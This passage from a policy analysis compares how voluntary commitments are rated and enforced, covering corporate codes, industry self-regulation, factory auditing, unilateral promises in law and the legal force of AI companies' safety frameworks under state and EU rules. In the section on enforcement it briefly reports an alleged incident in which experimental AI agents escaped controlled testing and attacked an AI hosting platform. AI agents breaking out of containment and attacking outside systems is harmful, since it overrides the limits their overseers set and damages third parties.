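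| Item | Highest grade | Nearest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Social, environmental and general issues (3 items) | All five topics in each area | None; this is breadth |
| Organisations targeted | The company's own operations | None; this is who must act |
| Geographic scope | One named country | Precision, weakly |
| Nature of the wording | Specific requirements or bans | Precision |
| Quantitative standards; time horizon (2 items) | Figures or dates for over 90 per cent of issues | Precision |
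| Reference to other standards | International standards | Precision |
| Monitoring system | Clear process and criteria | Precision about procedure |
| Who monitors | Legal authorities | Delegation |
| Sanctions on the company and on its partners (2 items) | Loss of business or contract | Obligation, in part |
| Financial commitment | Over $500,000, or 5 per cent of investment | Depth |
| Management commitment (added later) | Named firms or signatures | Obligation, weakly |

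The items cover precision most and obligation least. None covers whether a code is legally binding, perhaps because so few were. A code gets credit on the breadth items for covering a subject, however vaguely, as a trade agreement does on Lechner's lists of topics. A variant for child labour is better because it records whether the code states a minimum age, what the age is, and whether it applies in every country.

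In 1999 about 40 per cent of the company codes used only general wording. Another 11 per cent were specific throughout, compared with 54 per cent of the campaign groups' codes. In 58 per cent of company codes the company monitored itself, and another 32 per cent named no monitor. Business associations did worst, with three quarters of their codes naming no monitor and none threatening a member with severe sanctions. Kolk and van Tulder blame the search for a lowest common denominator, since vague statements attract more members to an association.

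The item on who monitors has six grades, ordered by increasing independence: the company itself, its trade association, professionals whom the company pays, a mixed group, campaigners alone, and legal authorities. Abbott and colleagues' scales measure authority instead. On this item, a campaign group that can only publish complaints ranks above a mixed panel whose decisions the company has promised to obey. A rater of private rules needs to record both independence and authority.

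### The OECD's inventory

The second scheme was simpler and covered more codes. Fliess and Matsudaira (1999), in *Codes of Corporate Conduct*, recorded mostly yes-or-no answers about 233 codes for the OECD. They noted which of five areas a code covered, whose conduct it addressed, and whether it cited international standards. They also noted whether the code was part of a contract, gave access to a label or logo, provided for monitoring, described the consequences of a breach, or gave outsiders a role.

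The contract item is the closest that either scheme comes to obligation in the legal sense. The items on monitoring and outsiders measure delegation, although internal monitoring delegates nothing. Precision is nearly absent, apart from the question about international standards, which 43 codes cited. The monitoring results differed sharply by author:

| Author of the code | No mention of monitoring | Internal only | External |
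|---|---|---|---|
| Individual companies | 41 | 63 | 3 |
| Business associations | 39 | 37 | 13 |
| Partnerships, unions and campaign groups | 6 | 18 | 9 |

Only 3 per cent of company codes provided for external monitoring, compared with 27 per cent of the codes in the last row. Across the whole inventory, 39 codes warned that a breach could end a business relationship. Most of these were company codes, and the party that could lose business was usually a supplier.

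A treaty normally binds the governments that wrote it, but a company can write a strict code that binds only other people, which complicates any score for obligation. Suppose a retailer's purchasing contract says, "The supplier shall employ nobody under 15. We may inspect the factory at any time." The supplier has a precise legal duty and an outside inspector, while the retailer has a right to inspect but no duty to do so. The rater has to score each party separately, or the supplier's duties will make the retailer look committed.

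The follow-up study, the OECD's *Codes of Corporate Conduct* (2001), looked more closely at the wording of 246 codes. Of the 56 that dealt with bribery, 39 per cent prohibited gifts or entertainment of "excessive" value, but only 5 per cent set a monetary limit. Penalties or other consequences for a breach appeared in 42 per cent of company codes and 78 per cent of those from partnerships. The OECD warned that its sample wasn't representative and that the texts couldn't show what companies did. Forty-nine codes referred to manuals or checklists that the researchers didn't have, so some probably scored lower than their full rules would have.

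Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports a later, similar count for artificial intelligence. Of the 634 non-binding programmes in its database, published between 2001 and 2019, about 30 per cent publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation. In the OECD's second study, 66 per cent of codes mentioned monitoring alone. The two databases define their items differently, and governments produced over a third of the AI programmes, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

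Negotiating with another party seems to improve the text of a company's commitments. Van Tulder, van Wijk and Kolk, in *From Chain Liability to Chain Responsibility*, compared the safety and health provisions of 30 companies that had negotiated agreements with international trade unions with those of 38 leading companies in similar industries. The negotiated group scored higher on likelihood of implementation. But companies willing to negotiate with unions may have been more careful already, and the score is based on the provisions in codes rather than on factory injuries.

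### Clubs with strong and weak swords

The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski treat a voluntary programme as a club. Members accept some costs in return for the good name that membership brings. A member that takes the good name and skips the work damages it for everyone, so the club needs what Prakash and Potoski call a sword. They grade its strength by three features:

- **Strong:** outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions.
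- **Medium:** outside audits and public disclosure.
- **Weak:** outside audits only.

Prakash and Potoski grade the strictness of a voluntary program's standards separately from its monitoring and enforcement, which they call its "sword", much as Raustiala separates a treaty's depth from its structure. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a weak sword. Outside auditors certify that a plant has the required management system, but the plant needn't publish the results. Even so, Prakash and Potoski found that American plants that joined reduced their pollution more than they otherwise would have.

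Audits belong under delegation, and sanctions are partly a matter of obligation. Disclosure needs its own score when private codes are rated. It doesn't fit any of the three dimensions, because publishing a report gives nobody authority over the company, but a newspaper or a customer can catch a broken promise only if the company releases the relevant facts. Treaty scholars could often leave disclosure out because governments watch one another and some treaties provide for inspections.

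### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provided a test of a programme without sanctions. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes Responsible Care's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply with a small reduction, such as using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the industry association. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently failed to comply,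 but it had never done so. Responsible Care would score low on legal obligation, middling at best on precision, and close to zero on delegation.

Some scholars expected it to work anyway, because they thought meetings, embarrassment in front of other executives and shared professional norms would push the laggards to comply. This is close to Finnemore and Toope's view that people follow rules they have helped to make and regard as legitimate. Economists expected companies to join for the reputation and then do little.

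King and Lenox tested these predictions with government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and measured how far above or below that level each plant was. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

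Companies that were dirtier than their industry's norm were more likely to be members of the programme. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. That comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. So the study is better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

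The comparison with non-members mattered a great deal because toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the period, so a before-and-after study of members alone could have credited Responsible Care with the decline. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Toxic releases are also only one of the things the codes covered, along with accident preparedness and transport safety.

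*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* examined the same question using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It used the characteristics of each company's other plants to correct for the possibility that companies that chose to join differed from those that did not. Members' plants again did worse than comparable plants outside the programme.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". Comparing two programmes can't establish that, since nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition. But a long list of practices and a respected association were not enough for Responsible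 Care.

### Rating certificates and labels

Certification schemes involve more outsiders than corporate codes do. In 1993, a year after governments had settled for the non-binding forest principles, campaigners and timber businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council. It set standards for managing forests and required independent auditors to check compliance. The American forest industry soon launched its own scheme, which at first relied on companies' own reports and later added independent certification. The rival schemes' written rules became more alike, especially in delegation, but critics still disputed whether the industry's standards demanded enough.

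Studies that rate labels for rigour face the same division between procedures and requirements. Hamish van der Ven, a political scientist, scored eco-labels by how closely their organisers followed recognised good practice for running such schemes. This is a sensible way to compare labels for fish, paper and coffee, whose requirements have little in common, but it can't show which label requires more of producers. For example, one paper label might have independent auditors, public consultation and a complaints panel but require only 5 per cent recycled fibre, while another requires 100 per cent but lets manufacturers certify themselves. The first has better procedures, but most mills could earn it without changing anything.

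### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing companies responded with two five-year programmes. More than 200 companies, many of them European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two global union federations. A smaller group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Both programmes sent engineers to inspect factories, published the findings and required members to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs.

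| Dimension | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | High: a contract with unions, which could enforce it | Moderate: an agreement among companies, with no union as a party |
| Precision | Fairly high: building standards and repair deadlines, but a vague duty to make repairs affordable | Fairly high: very similar building standards |
| Delegation | High: an independent chief inspector, a committee with equal union and company votes, then binding arbitration | Moderate: outside engineers and some outside directors, but no arbitration that unions could start |

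The programmes were nearly equal in precision. The main difference was in enforcement, which a rater who read only the technical standards would have missed. Enforcement was stronger under the Accord than under most treaties, because a union could take a company to arbitration and national courts could enforce the award under the same convention that covers commercial arbitration.

The unions used the procedure in 2016 to bring two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused two brands, whose names remain confidential, of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and of failing to help make the repairs affordable. The brands objected that the claims were inadmissible, but in September 2017 the tribunal allowed both cases to proceed, and both brands settled within months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150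 factories and the rest for a union fund that supports workers.

No arbitrator ever ruled on what the duty to make repairs affordable required. But the brands had to consider that one might, and at least one brand paid a large sum to avoid such a ruling.

The repair figures give less support to the stronger design. By the end of 2018, each programme reported that its factories had completed about nine in ten of the repairs required after the first inspections. Each programme measured its own progress, and some factories supplied members of both. Still, the figures suggest that factory owners made repairs because they risked losing customers under either programme. Arbitration instead addressed the failure of buyers to help pay for the safer buildings they demanded from suppliers.

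### Contracts and paid auditors

Private rules can therefore score high on all three dimensions, but they need a contract in place of a treaty, and a contract requires another party. In the Accord, the unions were that party. A code that a company publishes alone has no such party, and whether customers or investors can sue over it depends on national law.

Auditors fill much of the role that courts have under a treaty, though the comparison is loose. A court decides what a rule means once a dispute arises, while an auditor visits whether or not anyone has complained and usually just reports whether the factory meets a checklist. The factory or its customer often chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose clients by failing too many of them. Climate target validators that charge the companies they assess have a related conflict of interest. Kolk and van Tulder also cite studies in which auditors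 failed to see through suppliers' attempts to disguise conditions.

In August 2012 the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, received a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard with accredited outside auditors. A few weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. On paper the scheme had specific requirements, references to international standards and an independent monitor, so it would have scored well on most of the measures above.

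An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are hired greatly affects what they report. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, reported in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, auditors instead went to randomly assigned plants, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. But both groups of auditors were outsiders with the same formal task, so they would have received the same delegation score if it recorded only "external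 audit".

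## Whether a company can bind itself by its own published policy

The brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord could face arbitration because two union federations had signed it with them. An AI company's safety policy has no second signatory, so it isn't clear that anyone could bring a legal claim if the company ignored it. International lawyers have already faced this problem with governments, which sometimes make promises to no particular party.

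### A French promise to stop testing in the atmosphere

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the case. During 1974 its president and ministers announced several times that France would finish its atmospheric tests that year and test underground from then on. They made these statements at press conferences and before the United Nations General Assembly, among other places. In December 1974 the Court held, by nine votes to six, that the statements had legally bound France and that there was nothing left to decide.

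The Court reasoned that a public statement binds a state if the state intends it to. No other state has to accept the promise, reply to it or give anything in return. Because other governments may rely on such a promise in good faith, France could not arbitrarily change its mind.

The judges had to infer that France intended to be bound, since France had never described its announcements as a legal undertaking. Neither Australia nor New Zealand had thought the announcements firm enough to end the dispute. Some critics suspected that the Court had found a promise mainly to avoid ruling on whether the tests were lawful. The promise was also narrow. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the Court refused because its judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

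The Court was much stricter with Mali. In 1975 Mali's president told a journalist that his government would accept an African commission's ruling on its disputed border with Burkina Faso, even if the line ran through Mali's capital. The Court decided in 1986 that this remark had created no obligation. Mali could have signed an ordinary agreement with Burkina Faso, whereas France had been addressing the whole world and could hardly have bound itself except by a declaration.

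### The tests of 2006 and where the analogy stops

In 2006 the International Law Commission drew up ten guiding principles on when a unilateral declaration binds the state that makes it. The table applies their main tests to a typical AI safety policy, by analogy only.

| Test for a state's declaration | A typical AI safety policy |
|---|---|
| The state made it publicly | Passes |
| Someone with authority to bind the state made it | Usually passes, since senior management or the board approves the policy |
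| Its terms are clear and specific | Some clauses pass; in doubt, a court would read them narrowly |
| It shows a will to be bound | Doubtful, because companies usually call these policies voluntary |
| The circumstances and other states' reactions support that reading | Mixed |
| The state may not revoke it arbitrarily | Most policies reserve a right to amend |

The last test matters most for a text that its author keeps rewriting. Under the principles, whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms the declaration sets for revocation, how far others have relied on the declaration, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if rivals do not, it could point to earlier versions that had warned of such a change. Someone who had relied on the old promise, such as a legislator who had put off a bill, could argue that the revocation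 was arbitrary. I think Anthropic would probably win on these tests, because the warning was in the text.

The comparison with Mali also favours the company. A safety policy addresses the public at large, as France's statements did, but its author could also bind itself by signing a contract with a government, a union or a customer. On the Court's reasoning, a company that publishes a policy when it could have made such a contract gives some evidence that it didn't want a legal duty.

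The analogy fails at a more basic level because the principles are rules of international law that cover only states. A company's promise falls under national law, where enforcement generally depends on who accepted the promise or relied on it. Australia and New Zealand could at least claim that fallout was landing on their territory, but a promise to keep AI safe is meant to benefit nearly everyone, so any one person would struggle to show a special right to enforce it.

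### Codes that created no enforceable promise

A company can bind itself to strangers if it asks them to do something. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill did both and sued. An English court made the company pay because she had accepted its offer by using the product as directed. A company that publishes a safety policy doesn't ask readers to do anything, so it makes no offer for them to accept.

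Workers who made goods for Wal-Mart in China, Bangladesh and several other countries tried a different argument in *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, based on the code on pay, hours and child labour in Wal-Mart's supply contracts. They argued that Wal-Mart had promised to monitor its suppliers, and that they could enforce this promise because it was for their benefit. The code stated that Wal-Mart or its agent "will" take measures such as inspections. But this sentence stood under a heading about Wal-Mart's right to inspect, and in 2009 a federal appeals court read it as a right and not a duty. Because Wal-Mart had not promised the suppliers that it would monitor them, the workers had no such promise to enforce.

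A coder who scored that sentence by its verb would have rated it a firm commitment. The code was part of a contract, which gave the workers a stronger case in that respect than any member of the public would have against an AI company.

### When a statement can count as deception

Consumer law can apply to a published policy even though the policy has no counterparty. The test is whether the company misled people, so a complaint can succeed even if the company promised nothing to the person who made it.

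In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its Asian factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued in 1998, claiming that these statements were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, which the US constitution protects. In 2002 California's supreme court ruled by four votes to three that the statements were commercial speech, so the law on false advertising could apply. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, *Nike v. Kasky*, but then dismissed it without a decision. Nike settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to a labour monitoring group, so no court decided whether its statements were true.

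The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has often treated a broken privacy policy as deception. In a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, it also objected when the company loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data collected under the old ones. So a company may be free to change its policy for the future and still have obligations to people who relied on the earlier version.

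Deception law applies less easily to safety policies than to privacy policies. The FTC would have to show that a promise to pause development matters to people choosing a chatbot, which seems harder than showing that they care who sees their data. A promise such as "We will pause if X" also isn't false when the company writes it, unless the company never meant to keep it. A statement about current practice, such as "We evaluate every model before release", is true or false on the day a customer reads it, so it may be riskier to publish even though it often looks like the weaker commitment.

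In the summer of 2026 the FTC opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI under this general power. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena can give investigators internal records that outside readers of a policy never see, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law.

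A private suit followed on 12 November. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They rely on the same Californian unfair competition law that Kasky used. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property to sue under that law, although the state's supreme court has accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter the practice it is challenging.

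The opening of the complaint cites the companies' own warnings against them, including the statement in Anthropic's amended share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It doesn't ask the court to enforce their safety policies. A company that describes a danger frankly may therefore give evidence to people who want to stop its work.

A prospectus does have a counterparty, because investors can sue if it contains a materially false or misleading statement. Anthropic therefore took a legal risk when it told them that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. But investors sue over losses on their shares, which may have little to do with public safety. Courts also give companies a lot of leeway when their codes are vague. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders over its chief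 executive, who had resigned after breaking the company's code of ethics. The court held that such a code is aspirational and doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow it.

### Laws that attach to safety frameworks

Legislators have now supplied some of what contract law lacks. California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, and the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the developer breaks its own framework, only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

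A framework can become legally binding without any change to its wording, much as a World Bank loan agreement can turn the bank's internal policies into duties for the borrower. When that happens, a statement in the framework such as "We will pause development if X" becomes a legal obligation, and a court can decide what X means.

The company still chooses what to write. The California Legislature listed ten topics that a framework must describe, such as danger thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but set no minimum for any of them. The advocacy group ARI complains in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* that no existing law requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risk. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the approach more kindly, saying that the state trusts companies to design their own practices because they hold most of the expertise,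 and gives public bodies some power to check the results.

The company can also change its text, and it has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new framework with a justification. Suppose a framework requires a test by 1 March and the company sees in February that it will miss the date. It could remove the deadline on 28 February and publish the change on 30 March. The law doesn't settle which version the company had to follow in between, and it doesn't define "material". The duty is still better than an illusory promise, because the company has to follow its rule until it changes the rule and then explain the change in public.

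The maximum penalty for each violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. If a month's delay would cost $100 million, a company won't accept the delay just to avoid a $1 million fine. An official finding that it broke its safety rules might be a stronger deterrent, because it could alarm customers and investors.

SB 53 also addresses how violations are discovered. It forbids a company to retaliate against staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a violation to the attorney general. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

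An early dispute showed how much depends on a policy's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and called the wording ambiguous. A court could settle such an argument only if the attorney general chose to bring a case.

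In November 2026, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI, citing older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an incident in July, when experimental OpenAI agents reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has ruled on these claims yet. If they succeed, breaking a safety policy could have legal consequences even where no statute refers to that policy.

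SB 53's poor fit with the incident may be one reason to use older law. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the hack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that most of the incidents companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or enormous damage. This gap is in the duty to report incidents, which is separate from the duty to follow a framework. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend amendments.

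New York and Illinois have copied much of California's model. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes it as closely following SB 53. Legislators then amended it to bring the two laws closer. Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law bans false statements about compliance with a framework and doesn't allow private suits. The law also requires a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, a requirement that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two states. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audits don't start until 2028.

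The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable models, and a Code of Practice gives them one way to show compliance. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, signatories "will implement" the processes in their framework. At least once a year, they must assess how well they have followed the framework, including any breaches and the reasons for them. They must also include a changelog with every update and send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

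The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. But the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for these models, and it has said that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the code, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. A signatory that ignored its framework would not automatically have broken the Act, but it would have lost its easiest way of showing that it complied.

| Law | Must the company follow its own text? | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
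|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, explicitly | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Modelled on California's rule | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Modelled on California's rule, with yearly audits to follow | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
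| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it signs | European Commission, through the AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

The American rules may not last in this form. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state AI laws. A draft bill in Congress, described by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, would turn the three states' approach into a single federal one and displace other state law.

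### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

Once a law makes a company follow its framework, the company has to decide which of its promises to put in that framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and described it as its framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. It described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy, which could go further than the law or differ from it. OpenAI also keeps a compliance document separate from its main framework.

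Two identical sentences can therefore differ in legal force. If Anthropic's compliance document contains a promise to test for sabotage, the attorney general can seek a fine when the company skips the test. If only the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy contains it, the company can argue that the promise lies outside SB 53. That argument may fail, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the policy fits this description quite well whatever the company calls it. The law's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk also applies to both documents.

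The split makes versions harder to compare. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' safety frameworks. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance document, and its account of the revision did not connect the two. Zhu's codebook groups such moves with weakenings, which is reasonable for someone who reads only the main policy. But a promise that moves from a voluntary policy into a compliance document may gain legal force, so a rater needs both texts to tell whether it became weaker or stronger.

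Readers can't always get earlier versions of a company's policy. Anthropic's compliance document has a changelog covering four versions up to July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them. Zhu notes that outsiders can read Anthropic's account of what it changed but cannot check it.

### Whether legal duties lead to weaker text

SB 53 gives companies a reason to make weaker commitments. A company that writes "We will pause development if X" in its framework risks a fine if X happens and it doesn't pause, but it risks almost nothing if it writes "We may consider pausing development where appropriate" instead. A lawyer trying to reduce the company's legal risk will prefer the second wording.

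American employers reacted similarly in the 1980s, after several state courts held that promises of job security in staff handbooks could be enforceable contracts. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), a leading New Jersey case, the court said that an employer could avoid this result with a prominent disclaimer, and such disclaimers became routine. Nike also held back its next corporate responsibility report during the Kasky litigation. The Hewlett-Packard decision gives companies reason for the same caution, since a company whose code is aspirational has less to fear from its shareholders.

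The evidence from AI frameworks is less clear. Zhu found that 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, but companies were making such changes before any statute applied. When OpenAI replaced the first version of its framework in April 2025, 30 of the 32 changes to existing commitments were of these kinds. Across all seven companies, the share was 78 per cent in revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 72 per cent in those made after.

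If the law had caused a rush to weaker wording, the second figure would probably be higher. But each period had only six revisions, and companies could anticipate the law, so some may have softened their texts in advance. The coding is also limited because language models did much of it, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. The count also treats a change that both strengthens and weakens a promise as a weakening.

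The duty to justify changes might have discouraged companies from weakening their policies by making it embarrassing. So far it doesn't seem to have made revisions much easier to follow. Among companies that published some account of their changes, a reader couldn't properly identify 60 per cent of the changes from that account before the law and 67 per cent after it. A company can give a sincere reason for a new version without listing the promises it dropped. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction.

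xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision at all, although Zhu counted 44 material changes in it, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. If that document is the company's framework under SB 53, and the changes were material in the law's sense, a justification was due within 30 days.

A minimum standard for the text would reduce the temptation to say little. The European code partly provides one. The European Commission's chapter requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. A framework that promised only to consider pausing wouldn't satisfy this. But each company still proposes its own levels, and one that wanted to avoid constraints could set them high and leave the AI Office to argue for lower ones.

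## What outside validation of corporate climate targets delegates

A company that chooses its own climate target can pick an easy one, just as an AI developer can set its danger levels high. Since 2015, thousands of companies have sent their climate targets to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), an outside organisation that judges whether the targets are ambitious enough. SBTi, a charity registered in England and Wales, grew out of a partnership between environmental groups and a United Nations business network. It has no legal power over the companies it judges, so it isn't obvious that its work counts as delegation.

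### Whether delegation requires legal authority

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) says that international delegation occurs when at least two states authorise an international body to decide something or to act. The decisions needn't be binding. The United Nations Committee against Torture's comments on governments' reports bind nobody, but they qualify because states gave the committee the job of making them. The same comments wouldn't qualify if a campaign group published them on its own initiative. Private bodies can also receive delegated authority, as when the European Commission told member states to follow the standards of a privately funded accounting board.

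SBTi's work falls outside this definition of international delegation because no group of states authorised it, not because it lacks legal power. In 2022 the United States proposed requiring its largest federal contractors to get SBTi's approval for their targets, but it withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Even if the requirement had taken effect, it wouldn't have met the definition, because only one state would have granted the authority.

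Abbott and colleagues' version is broader because it covers authority that "states and other actors" grant to third parties. Companies that apply to SBTi grant it some authority by accepting its criteria, sending it data, letting it publish the outcome and agreeing to rules on how to advertise the result. A campaign group that rates climate plans uninvited may have just as much influence, but companies have not granted it any authority.

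Bradley and Kelley also separate eight types of authority, which help to show what the companies hand over.

| Type of authority | Nearest equivalent in SBTi's system |
|---|---|
| Legislative (making or amending binding obligations) | None |
| Regulatory (filling in or interpreting obligations) | SBTi writes and revises the criteria |
| Adjudicative (deciding a dispute) | Partial: a validator decides whether a target meets the criteria |
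| Monitoring and enforcement | A public list of companies, with a label for lapsed commitments |
| Agenda-setting | Weak: new rules make a company's board take responsibility for the target |
| Research and advice | Methods, tools and guidance |
| Policy implementation | None, since companies cut their own emissions |
| Redelegation | SBTi can recognise other organisations as validators |

The companies let an outsider decide what a good target is, but so far they have kept much more control over the evidence on whether they meet it. A rater who recorded only that the targets were externally validated would miss this difference.

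### How a company gets a validated target

The usual route has five steps.

1. The company publicly commits to setting a target. SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy* then gives it 24 months to submit one.
2. It measures its emissions in a base year and works out a target using one of SBTi's methods.
3. It submits the target and pays a fee. SBTi Services, a subsidiary, checks the target against the published criteria.
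4. If the target passes, SBTi lists it on a public dashboard.
5. The company reports its emissions every year.

Under a common method, a company must plan to cut its direct emissions and those from its purchased energy by at least 4.2 per cent of the base-year figure each year. If it emitted 100,000 tonnes in a base year of 2020, its 2030 target must be no higher than 58,000 tonnes, a cut of 42 per cent over ten years. A target of 70,000 tonnes would fail validation. Most outside checks in corporate codes, by contrast, let the company decide how much to demand of itself.

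SBTi's Technical Council approves the criteria and its board adopts them. SBTi gets its money from core funders, grants for particular projects, and validation fees meant to cover the cost of the service. Applicants therefore pay the body that assesses their targets, as factories often pay their auditors.

In October 2026, SBTi's *Target dashboard* listed 12,162 companies with validated targets, including 2,846 with net-zero targets, and 2,320 with active commitments. The combined total was 14,325, so 157 companies must appear in both groups, probably because they have one validated target and have promised another. The number with validated targets has grown quickly from 9,764 at the end of 2025, according to SBTi's *Corporate climate target-setting up 40% in 2025* (2026).

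### Checking a target and checking emissions

Validation establishes that a target meets SBTi's criteria, while verification of performance would be needed to establish that the company has met the target. If the company with the 58,000-tonne target passed validation in 2022 and emitted 90,000 tonnes in 2030, the validation would still have been correct.

SBTi's *Standard & system overview* (2026) states that neither SBTi nor any validator independently verifies the emissions data that companies provide. Each company, along with any outside firm it hires to check its figures, remains responsible for their accuracy. If a company emitted 80,000 tonnes in 2020 but reported 100,000, it could meet a target of a 42 per cent cut by reducing its actual emissions by 27.5 per cent.

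SBTi added a check on performance in Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, which it published in June 2026 and describes in its *Main Changes Document* (2026). Companies can use this version from early 2027 and must use it for any target they submit after 31 January 2028.

| Question | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target ambitious enough? | SBTi Services decides | A validator that SBTi recognises decides |
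| Are the emissions figures right? | The company is responsible | The company is responsible, but larger companies need outside assurance |
| Did the company meet the target? | The company reports its own progress | The company assesses its progress, larger companies have the assessment assured, and a validator reviews it |

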